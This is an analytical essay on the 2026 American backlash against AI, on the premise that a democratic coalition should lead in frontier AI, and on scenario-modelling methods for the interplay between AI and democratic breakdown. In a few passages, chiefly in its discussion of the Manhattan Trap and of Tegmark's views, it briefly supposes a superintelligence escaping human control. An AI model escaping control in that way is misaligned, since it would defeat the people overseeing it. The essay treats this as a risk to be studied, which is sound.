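Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to WilmerHale. Many voters worried about their own jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate day and night. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI.

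In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since a person who would have voted Democratic anyway can still call AI a major factor. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest AI mattered through other issues, such as the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

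The campaign groups' record supports Hashim's judgement. AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million on congressional races according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and $72.3 million according to Gage. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

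Public First, a network that received large donations from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards and backed candidates of both parties, so its record is a rough test of whether a pro-safety position won votes. All four Democrats on Gage's list of its candidates won, but four of the five Republicans lost. Party predicted the results much better than Public First's support did. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaign against AI money. All their targets lost, but nearly all were Republicans in a Democratic wave.

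In an earlier race, a June primary in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, AI super PACs had changed tactics because of the bipartisan backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

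Local ballot measures are better evidence of a backlash, because voters did not have to choose a party. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures on data centres across ten states. Voters may have cared more about noise, water and electricity prices than about AI, but the results could still slow AI development. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity.

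### Limits on AI with support in both parties

The most drastic proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

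Public opinion favours regulating AI over prohibiting it. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Far more people, 86%, favour independent safety standards, even if those standards slow development.

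Democratic and Republican voters share many priorities for AI policy. Labow reports that similar shares of each want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, though the two groups differ more over the environment and competition with other countries. Politicians from both parties have sometimes agreed too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim expects stronger legislation to pass in early 2027.

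### What robots did to elections

Research on industrial robots suggests that automation can move votes even when no candidate campaigns on it. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compares local labour markets in the United States. Its measure of exposure to robots works roughly like this:

Exposure of a place = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs at the start) × (later growth in robots per worker in that industry)

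If car factories add 10 robots per thousand workers, the exposure score rises by 2 points in a place with 20% of its jobs in car factories and by 0.2 points in a place with 2%. Frey and his colleagues tested whether more exposed places moved further towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. Local politics or a weak local economy might affect how many robots American firms buy, so the researchers also used robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the same American industries.

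More exposed places moved further towards Trump. Frey and his colleagues estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each of the three by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have changed the outcome.

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) finds that higher exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The increase was a few percentage points at most for a typical difference in exposure. Higher exposure also reduced people's satisfaction with democracy and their sense that they could influence politics. The study uses district election results and surveys of individual voters. For the surveys, the researchers estimated each person's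 exposure from characteristics such as education and from the region's earlier pattern of employment, rather than from the person's current job, because robots might already have pushed that person out of a more vulnerable one.

These findings may not carry over to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Factory jobs were concentrated in certain towns, and in the United States some of those towns were in closely contested states. Many office jobs are in big cities that already vote heavily Democratic. Graduates also vote more often than other people and find it easier to lobby. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which graduates were the group most worried about their jobs. Their politics also differ from those of factory workers, so they might turn to the left, or to a party that promises to protect their professions.

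Past cases provide little evidence on this question, because earlier office technology mostly helped educated workers. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) found that British workers who gained from digital technology became more likely to vote, and more likely to vote Conservative. Politicians also rarely mentioned robots in campaign speeches, so they could blame imports or immigrants for the damage from automation. Voters who lose work to AI will have well-known companies to blame, and 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll already had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

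### When a backlash threatens democracy

An anti-AI backlash threatens the plans of AI companies, but not necessarily democracy. If a majority dislikes what an industry is doing, elects people who promise to restrain it, and gets laws that do so, democracy is working, even if the laws are unwise. A ban on data centres might raise prices or help China, but voters can see those effects and repeal the ban. The backlash endangers democracy when people stop accepting courts, elections or peaceful opposition as limits on what they may do about AI. The four branches below all start from today's level of public concern.

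### Ordinary legislation absorbs it

The environmental movement is a good precedent. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. By the end of the year, Congress had passed the Clean Air Act with only one vote against it, in the House, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, had signed it.

Something similar could happen with AI in 2027. Hashim calculates that Senate Democrats may need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and thinks Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. That is optimistic, because Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow down. If such a bill became law, governance strength over companies would rise. Democracy would probably become a little more stable, because voters would have seen an election produce something they wanted. The weak point is enforcement, since the president can now probably fire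 the leaders of most regulatory agencies at will.

### A new alignment forms

ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* quotes the political scientist Matt Levendusky, who thinks either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach. The Democrats start with an advantage because their voters are more worried. But Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over AI and voters in 2028 to judge whether it achieved anything.

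The alternative is an alliance across parties. Gage sees left-wing and Trump-supporting populists already on the same side against data centres. In Germany, such a movement could form its own party. The Greens, who grew partly out of protests against nuclear power, entered the federal parliament in 1983, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. American voting rules disadvantage small parties, so an anti-AI alliance would have to win primaries inside the two major ones. That became harder with the midterms, when most of the Republicans backed by Public First lost their races.

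A lasting cross-party alliance could pass strong AI rules and keep them in place. It might also reduce polarization, since people who disagree about abortion or immigration would need one another's votes. If AI instead became one more issue that divides Democrats from Republicans, each new government might repeal the last one's rules, and losing an election would seem even more dangerous to both sides.

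### An anti-democratic movement captures it

Distrust of both parties leaves room for an outsider, who could describe AI companies as an enemy within, win an election, and then use emergency powers to seize their models and data centres. The public would support these first steps because it already disliked the companies. By the time the government used the same powers against newspapers or judges, it would control the most capable AI systems in the country.

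In this branch the state gains power over companies and becomes less accountable to courts and voters. The candidate only needs to oppose AI's current owners, not AI itself. An early sign would be a bill that strictly limits private developers but exempts the police, the intelligence agencies and the president's staff. Many of the 52% who worry most about people misusing AI might support such a bill without noticing the exemption.

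### Violence or repression follows

Sabotage of data centres or attacks on AI researchers would probably weaken the case for regulation. Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote among white Americans living nearby, while violent ones reduced it and probably caused the party to lose the 1968 presidential election. Companies would also have an excuse for more secrecy, and officials could treat whistleblowers and peaceful protesters as accomplices. Oversight would be weaker even if the police caught everyone responsible, and the harm to democracy would be greater if the government used the attacks to ban organizations or put soldiers on the streets.

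Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Most of these workers had no vote, and they had already tried legal means. Parliament had rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808 and repealed old protections for wool workers in 1809. Americans who dislike AI, however, can vote, and in November they won nearly every local measure on data centres. Anyone writing a scenario in which many of them turn to violence should first explain why those victories had no effect, perhaps because courts struck the measures down or Congress overrode them.

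## Does it hold that a democratic coalition leads in frontier AI?

Much advice on AI and national security assumes that democracies must build the most powerful systems first. An American backlash against AI would alarm people who hold this view. They tend to treat "the United States and its allies" and "the democracies" as the same group, and to expect that group to remain democratic after the United States has gained a large lead.

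### Who holds the premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for a democratic lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. He says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in weapons technology over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people and won the ground war in 100 hours.

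Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to be about two years ahead, so that they can stop for six months without losing their lead if their AI starts to look unsafe. He proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. There is little sign of a two-year lead yet, since the best openly released Chinese models are only some months behind.

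Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use military superiority as pressure and access to AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its worst adversaries preferred to join. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy. He hopes that it might do so if democracies controlled the best systems, because they could then get uncensored information to people under autocratic rule. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that democracies must "work together to lead in AI" or risk "techno-authoritarianism".

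By January 2026 Amodei trusted democracies less. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wants to arm them with AI, but he ranks them second among the actors most likely to use it for tyranny. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, and both AI companies and other autocracies with large data centres rank below democracies with advanced AI. He notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding, though he doesn't name any. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, because a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

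### What RAND's coalition scenario assumes

"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" is the first of the eight futures that Pavel and colleagues describe for RAND. They start with it because many policymakers and technologists hope for it. In this scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The technology helps defenders as much as attackers, so governments can safely allow wide use. The United States and its allies adopt AGI faster than their rivals, agree on common transatlantic rules, and restrict exports of chips and data, after which their lead grows.

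| Assumption | What Pavel and colleagues say about it |
|---|---|
| The US leads in research and talent | This takes steady investment and skilled immigrants |
| US companies and agencies adopt AGI quickly | If AGI isn't profitable, the government may have to pay for it |
| A technical lead brings geopolitical power | Unclear, since a fast follower might gain as much |
| Allies share markets and enforce chip controls | Essential, because the US does not control the chip supply chain alone |
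| Developers can make AGI reliable | Researchers still disagree about whether and how |
| The members remain democracies | Nothing |

Only the title describes the scenario's members as democracies. Neither the story nor the list of assumptions mentions elections, courts or limits on the executive. Pavel and colleagues warn that a split among allies could ruin the plan, but they don't consider that a change of regime in Washington might cause one.

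Domestic politics can also weaken the scenario's stated assumptions. The scenario depends on foreign talent and strong research universities, for example, but in 2025 the Trump administration froze research funding and set a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas.

### Four claims in one premise

The premise combines four claims: the leading country is a democracy, it will stay one after pulling ahead, its allies will keep trusting it, and elected governments, not companies, hold the power. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. The 80% is an invented figure, used to illustrate that the premise can be unlikely even when each claim is likely.

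The United States is still a democracy by most measures, but V-Dem no longer counts it as a liberal one, and the argument for trusting an American lead depends on liberal limits on government power. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that the US government should run the development of superintelligence because courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. He adds that the country will need such a project "regardless of the Administration". But if those restraints are the reason to trust the government, an administration that weakens them deserves less trust.

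No country has ever had a decisive lead in AI, so nobody knows whether a democracy would survive gaining one. Aschenbrenner himself gives a good reason to doubt that it would. He warns that a dictator could program a robot army to be "perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of a coup or a popular revolt. An American army of the same robots would also have no generals to refuse illegal orders.

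The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models was an early test of whether a democracy would accept limits on its own use of AI. A month earlier, in a 2026 essay, Amodei had explained why the law might not be enough. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could turn those recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. Nothing shows that the Pentagon planned to do this, but it rejected a supplier's limits while the United States was still well short of a decisive lead and had to worry about competition.

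### Do the allies still trust the leader?

Political trust between the United States and its allies has fallen sharply. In March 2025 the Trump administration cut off intelligence to Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. In a Pew survey that spring, 59% of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country. Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every ally, and in January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with additional tariffs because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. He dropped the threat within days.

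The United States and Europe also seem far from adopting the common rules in RAND's scenario. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

Cooperation has lasted better where the allies' interests coincide. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence-related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. That December the United States launched Pax Silica, an agreement with Japan, South Korea and others to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both closed autocracies, joined the following month, so this US-led coalition is not limited to democracies.

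Older alliances have not required their members to be democracies either. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and the NATO treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Scenario authors should therefore not assume that a coalition would break up if its leader became an autocracy. Members might stay for protection or for access to chips.

Chip controls are the coalition's main practical tool, and they have weakened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review by Dubach, found that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology were holding up. But no coordinated democratic coalition had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls. In December 2025, for example, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Dutch and Japanese companies had given up Chinese sales partly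 because Washington asked them to, and they may be less willing to do so again.

Allies may also worry about depending on American AI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues expect AGI to intensify coercion between countries (*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, 2025). After the dispute over Greenland, a European government could reasonably fear coercion by the United States as well as by China.

### Do governments or companies hold the power?

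Aschenbrenner expected the leading American laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government project by 2027 or 2028. Otherwise, he thought, a chief executive might have the power to "literally coup the US government". His forecast could still come true, but Dubach found no merger and no use of the Defense Production Act to create one.

Private owners still control the leading developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes in Google's parent company, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Some of their funding comes from autocracies. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for instance, invested in Anthropic in 2025, though its minority stake does not give it control.

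The US government has shown that it can delay these companies' releases, but it does not decide what they build, and Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can restrain them. Firmer government control would give elected officials more power, but it would also make it easier for a president to end democracy, unless Congress and the courts shared that control.

### Could winning the race end the winner's democracy?

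Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument two assumptions behind the race to superintelligence: it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres first. A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

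Racing increases the danger to democracy because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public input. In the RAND game run by Predd and colleagues, some players favoured bypassing normal government processes in response to the same pressure.

In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the decision to build superintelligence depends heavily on the winner's regime. The United States in this example believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. If losing control and being at China's mercy are equally bad, the United States should build it, because the 10% risk of the first is smaller than the 20% risk of the second.

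The example leaves out the danger to democracy at home. Let x be the chance that a superintelligence under human control ends American democracy, and treat that as equally bad:

Risk of going ahead = 0.1 + 0.9x

This risk exceeds 20% once x is above about 11%. In this example, someone who is very confident in American institutions should favour building superintelligence, but someone who thinks they have a one-in-eight chance of failing should not.

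Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2. Someone who thought the winner could control its AI and remain a democracy might give the lone racer more than 10 points. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would race whatever the other did.

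The model treats each country as a single rational actor, but leaders' interests can differ from their country's. A president who expected to command the superintelligence might see concentrated power as a benefit, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose. The danger to democracy is therefore a good reason for citizens and legislators to oppose a race, but it may not persuade the people who decide. War and loss of control threaten rulers too, so an agreement would probably have to be based on those dangers.

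In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark objects that nobody knows how to control AGI, so if the United States races China, "the only winners will be machines". He wants each country to set binding safety standards and build only "tool AI", systems that developers can show to be controllable. If he is right about AGI, it hardly matters whether a democracy builds it first. But the regime would matter a great deal under his alternative, because somebody would control the tools.

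*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting what governments will do, but officials who believe his prediction can help make it come true.

### Would an authoritarian lead be worse?

The main reply to these objections is that somebody will lead, and an autocracy would be worse than a democracy. Amodei points out that China already combines advanced AI, one-party rule and high-tech surveillance. AI would free China's rulers from relying on people who might refuse orders. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, the leader might become impossible to catch. A democracy might abuse such a lead, but an autocracy would start with no independent courts or free elections to stop the abuse.

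This is a strong argument against letting China win. It is weaker against Katzke and Futerman, who want both countries to hold back. The disagreement therefore depends on whether each country could verify that the other was complying. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would be unstable, because a secret lead of a few months might be decisive. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that such a project would be separate from the rest of the economy. Their reply looks optimistic, since companies can use the same data centres to serve customers and to develop new models.

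The reply also assumes that the alternative to a Chinese lead is a democratic one. If the United States became an autocracy, an authoritarian government would lead either way. Amodei's own warning about repression would then apply to Americans. He argues that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves.

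### How the advice changes if the leader's regime is uncertain

Some of the coalition's advice makes sense whatever happens to American democracy. Keeping the best chips from China, for example, slows an autocratic rival without giving a president much new power at home. Merging the leading companies into one government project would give a president such power, so whether it makes sense depends on what happens to American democracy.

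Aschenbrenner argues that a single project could protect its models from Chinese spies, pool the available chips, and slow down for safety without being overtaken by an American competitor. Several projects would be easier to steal from. But if a president misused one company's AI, the others would still have systems good enough to expose or resist the misuse.

Suppose a single project gives the democracies a 90% chance of staying ahead of China, and several projects give them 80%. If Congress and the courts are strong, the leading country has a 95% chance of remaining a democracy with one project and 97% with several. If they are weak, the figures are 75% and 90%. The table multiplies these invented numbers to find the chance that a democracy leads and remains a democracy.

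| Checks on the executive | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 86% | 78% |
| Weak | 68% | 72% |

The single project is better than several only when the checks are strong. An adviser who is unsure how strong they will be should choose it only if strong checks have at least a 36% chance. Bright Line Watch's experts put that chance at 24% for 2032, which favors several projects. Different numbers could reverse this result, but waiting is also safer because a government can merge several projects later, whereas it would be much harder to break up a single project that a president already controlled.

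Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project that several democracies govern together. It argues that such a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so most of the members are unlikely to have such a leader at the same time.

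That protection would be worth little if all the data centres were in the United States, where a president could lock the other members out. The allies could ask to host a share of the computing power and to see the logs of how officials used the models. They have leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan produces most of the best chips. They would have to bargain early, because a country with a large enough lead in AI might learn to make both itself.

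## How can feedback between AI and regime change be put into a scenario model?

A president who controls a national AI project may find it easier to weaken Congress, and a weakened Congress may then stop supervising the project. A scenario author can include both effects in a small spreadsheet model. Every number in the ten-year model below is invented.

### A ten-year model

Take a democracy with a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year. It survives each year with probability 0.98, so the chance of a breakdown within ten years is:

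1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Now suppose advanced AI arrives at the end of year five and raises the yearly risk to 6%, perhaps because machines have replaced officials who would have refused an illegal order. The chance becomes:

1 − (0.98^5 × 0.94^5) ≈ 34%

If AI arrived three years earlier, the figure would be 41%. The starting risk matters even more. If the yearly risk started at 0.4%, which is compatible with the record of rich democracies, and AI still tripled it, the ten-year chance would be only 8%. The model is useful for showing how its parts interact, but the 34% is not a forecast.

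The next step is to add governance. Oversight counts as strong here only if the state can control AI developers and the public can hold the state to account. Suppose that after ten years oversight has a 60% chance of being strong if democracy has survived and a 20% chance if it has failed. The chance of weak oversight is then:

(0.663 × 0.4) + (0.337 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Without AI, the probability of weak oversight would be 47%. In the model, AI raises this probability only indirectly, by endangering democracy, which supports oversight.

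### What a grid hides

The chance of a breakdown with weak oversight is 27%, because breakdowns have a probability of 0.337 and oversight is weak in 80% of them (0.337 × 0.8). Many authors would make regime and oversight the two axes of a grid. If they treated the axes as independent, they would multiply 0.337 by the overall probability of weak oversight, 0.535, and get only 18%.

| After ten years | If the axes were independent | In the model |
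|---|---|---|
| Democracy survives, strong oversight | 31% | 40% |
| Democracy survives, weak oversight | 35% | 27% |
| Democracy fails, strong oversight | 16% | 7% |
| Democracy fails, weak oversight | 18% | 27% |

Assuming independence makes the mixed futures look too likely and the best and worst ones too unlikely. A government that based its plans on the first column would be poorly prepared for losing both democracy and control over AI.

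Most grids have no probabilities, so readers can't see this error. Each box, including the one with a 7% chance, gets a name and a story of about the same length. The standard advice is to pick unrelated axes. *The Futures Toolkit*, a British government manual, says categories "should be independent of each other", and UNDP, the United Nations development agency, gives similar guidance. The aim is to produce four contrasting stories, but important political factors are rarely independent. UNDP's example crosses the speed of technology adoption with social cohesion, and rapid adoption that destroyed jobs could easily reduce cohesion. For AI governance, the OECD (2024) crossed "safety and responsibility" with "inclusion and access", and a government that can deliver one is probably better at delivering the other.

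*Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* finds that practitioners interpret the grid in very different ways. One reasonable defence of the grid is that an unlikely future can still be worth exploring. That defence works for a workshop meant to surprise people, but not for a ministry dividing its budget between the four scenarios.

Larger scenario sets deal with related factors by deleting combinations that make no sense. For its first AI scenarios, GO-Science combined five uncertainties into 32 futures, tested the outcomes against one another, cut the list to 13 and had experts vote for the final five. This method removes impossible combinations but can't show that a remaining one is unlikely. A reviewer who found a scenario combining a failed democracy with strong oversight would have to delete it or give it the same weight as the rest.

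### Letting weak oversight endanger democracy

In the model, half of the futures with weak oversight end in breakdown, compared with 14% of those with strong oversight. Despite this difference, hiring more AI inspectors would do nothing to protect democracy in the model so far, because the regime affects oversight but not the other way around.

To add the missing effect, give oversight a score out of 100, starting at 80, and treat the yearly risk of breakdown as a measure of how far the president has escaped the usual checks. Each point of risk above 2% costs oversight 5 points, because a less constrained president can fire more inspectors. Every 10 points that oversight loses add 1 point to the next year's risk, because a president can more easily turn unsupervised AI systems against opponents. From year six, with risk in percentage points:

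Risk = 6 + (80 − last year's oversight) / 10

Oversight = 80 − 5 × (risk − 2)

In year six the risk is 6%, which lowers oversight to 60. That raises the risk in year seven to 8%, which lowers oversight to 50, and so on. One extra point of risk this year adds half a point next year, so the loop has a gain of 0.5. With any gain below 1, the increases shrink and the risk levels off, in this case at 10%. If every 10 points of lost oversight added 2 points of risk instead of 1, the gain would be 1 and the risk would rise by 4 points every year.

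| Year | No loop | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| 9 | 6% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 6% | 9.75% | 22% |
| Breakdown within ten years | 34% | 42% | 58% |

Elections can interrupt the loop. If voters choose a new president at the end of year seven who restores oversight to 80, the total with a gain of 0.5 falls only from 42% to 38%, because AI is still there and the loop starts again. *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017) models democratic institutions and voters' values as two quantities that affect each other with a lag, partly because voters wait years for an election. A loop that runs once a year can repeat several times before voters get a chance to stop it.

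Existing models often include only part of this feedback loop. In Peterson's model, for instance, AI doesn't affect the chance of an autocratic successor. If job losses from AI helped autocrats win elections, the model would understate the danger.

### Cross-impact analysis

A spreadsheet becomes hard to manage when a dozen factors all affect one another. Cross-impact balance analysis, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle pioneered in the early 2000s, replaces probabilities with simple scores. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or inhibits each state of another, for instance on a scale from −3 to +3. For regime and oversight, the scores might be:

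| Effect of | Democracy survives | Democracy fails | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy survives | | | +1 | −1 |
| Democracy fails | | | −2 | +2 |
| Strong oversight | +1 | −1 | | |
| Weak oversight | −2 | +2 | | |

A combination is consistent if every factor is already in the state that the others promote most. Democracy with strong oversight and failed democracy with weak oversight are both consistent, but the two mixed combinations are not. The analyst then repeatedly changes the inconsistent combinations to try to make them consistent, and the result depends on which factors change at each step. Changing only the factor under the most pressure turns both mixed cases into failed democracy with weak oversight. Changing both factors at once turns each mixed case into the other, so the process never reaches a consistent combination.

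*Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes the largest recent application to politics, a model of the whole world from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The model has 11 factors, including type of government and the rollout of information technology, and 1,832 scores. Of about 4 million combinations, only 11 are fully consistent. One of these pairs illiberal democracy with an unmanaged rollout, and about 1.7 million other combinations lead to it. Another, which Homer-Dixon calls the "Hope Attractor", pairs strong democracy with a managed rollout, and about 52,000 lead to it.

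An earlier version of the model, described in *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), also produced a consistent future in which a strong autocracy manages the rollout, so good management of technology doesn't require democracy. That version used a different rule for changing inconsistent combinations, and only about 11,000 combinations led to the Hope Attractor.

Homer-Dixon goes too far in describing the Hope Attractor as "neither speculative nor aspirational" on the grounds that it emerges from the mathematics. The mathematics only tests whether the team's own judgments fit together. The small example above also shows why consistent futures may not be the most probable, although the 2025 paper treats them as such. Three of the example's four combinations end in failed democracy with weak oversight, which has a 27% chance in the ten-year model. Democracy with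 weak oversight also has a 27% chance, yet the method rejects it as unstable. An unstable situation can still last longer than a scenario that covers only a few years.

The method needs experts who can defend every score. Adding one factor with two states to the Cascade model, such as whether one company or several control the best AI, would take a manageable 180 more judgments. The method can show whether one condition makes another more likely, which some simpler approaches can't. For example, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) presents a framework for AI risk with 14 factors and over 15 million combinations, but it scores each pair of conditions by averaging experts' separate ratings of the two.

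Standard cross-impact analysis also gives end states without dates. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) addresses this by running many random simulations through a series of dates, which produces paths as well as end states. An AI scenario needs those paths because it matters whether Congress weakens before or after the milestone.

### Causal loop diagrams

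A causal loop diagram is easier to make because it needs no numbers. The author draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and marks it plus if the two move in the same direction or minus if they move in opposite directions. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) explains that reinforcing loops amplify a change and balancing loops counteract it. In the ten-year model, higher risk lowers oversight and lower oversight raises risk. The two minus signs cancel out, so the loop is reinforcing.

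Khalil, Woodrow and colleagues (2025) drew such a map in *Understanding Democratic Erosion*, for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The map has five reinforcing loops: anti-democratic actors gaining power, institutions and norms weakening, entrenched division, loss of faith in democracy, and political violence. A scenario author could use it to find where AI might speed up a loop, such as AI-made propaganda deepening division.

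Khalil and colleagues describe the map as conceptual and say that applying it to a country requires knowledge of local actors and conditions. They also stress that decline is neither inevitable nor irreversible, but all five of their loops make it worse. A scenario author who borrows these loops should add balancing ones, such as voters punishing a leader who attacks the courts, because otherwise the scenario can only show decline.

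The main limitation of a causal loop diagram is that it shows a system's structure and not its behaviour, as *The Structure, the Dynamics and the Survivability of Social Systems* points out. The versions of the ten-year model with gains of 0.5 and 1 have the same diagram, but the risk of breakdown is 42% in one and 58% in the other.

### Simulated people and real players

Agent-based simulation starts with individuals. The author gives each simulated person rules for how to act and lets a computer work out what happens when thousands of them interact. In a well-known 2002 model of civil violence by Joshua Epstein, simulated citizens move around a grid among police officers. A citizen rebels if:

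hardship × (1 − the government's legitimacy) − perceived risk of arrest > a fixed threshold

The perceived risk falls as more people nearby rebel, so one rebellion can set off others. Epstein found that a sudden loss of legitimacy could cause a mass uprising, while a larger loss spread over small steps did not, because the police could arrest the few new rebels at each step. This fits the observation that leaders often dismantle democracy gradually. An author could add AI surveillance by letting the police see further.

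The method needs believable rules for every kind of person, and its results can change completely if those rules change. The citizens in Epstein's model respond only to grievance and fear. Nobody knows what rule would describe tax officials who have learned that an AI system can do their job and will obey any order.

Tabletop games avoid this problem by using people, who can make moves a programmer might never have anticipated. But they are a poor source of probabilities. Two of the Transition Integrity Project's four games about the 2020 election ended with two people claiming the presidency. Even if all four had started from the same election result, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

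A game about feedback needs several rounds that continue past the first crisis, with the political result of one round changing the rules of the next. If the president's team fires the inspectors in round one, the team playing Congress should get no test results in round two.

### Why nobody can measure the feedback yet

All these methods need someone to judge how strongly AI and the regime affect each other, at least when turning the results into probabilities. Even without AI, feedback in politics is hard to measure. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, used data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2001 to study what strengthens democracy and what democracy strengthens. In a standard linear model, which gives each cause one constant effect, democracy had no clear effect on civil society or the rule of law.

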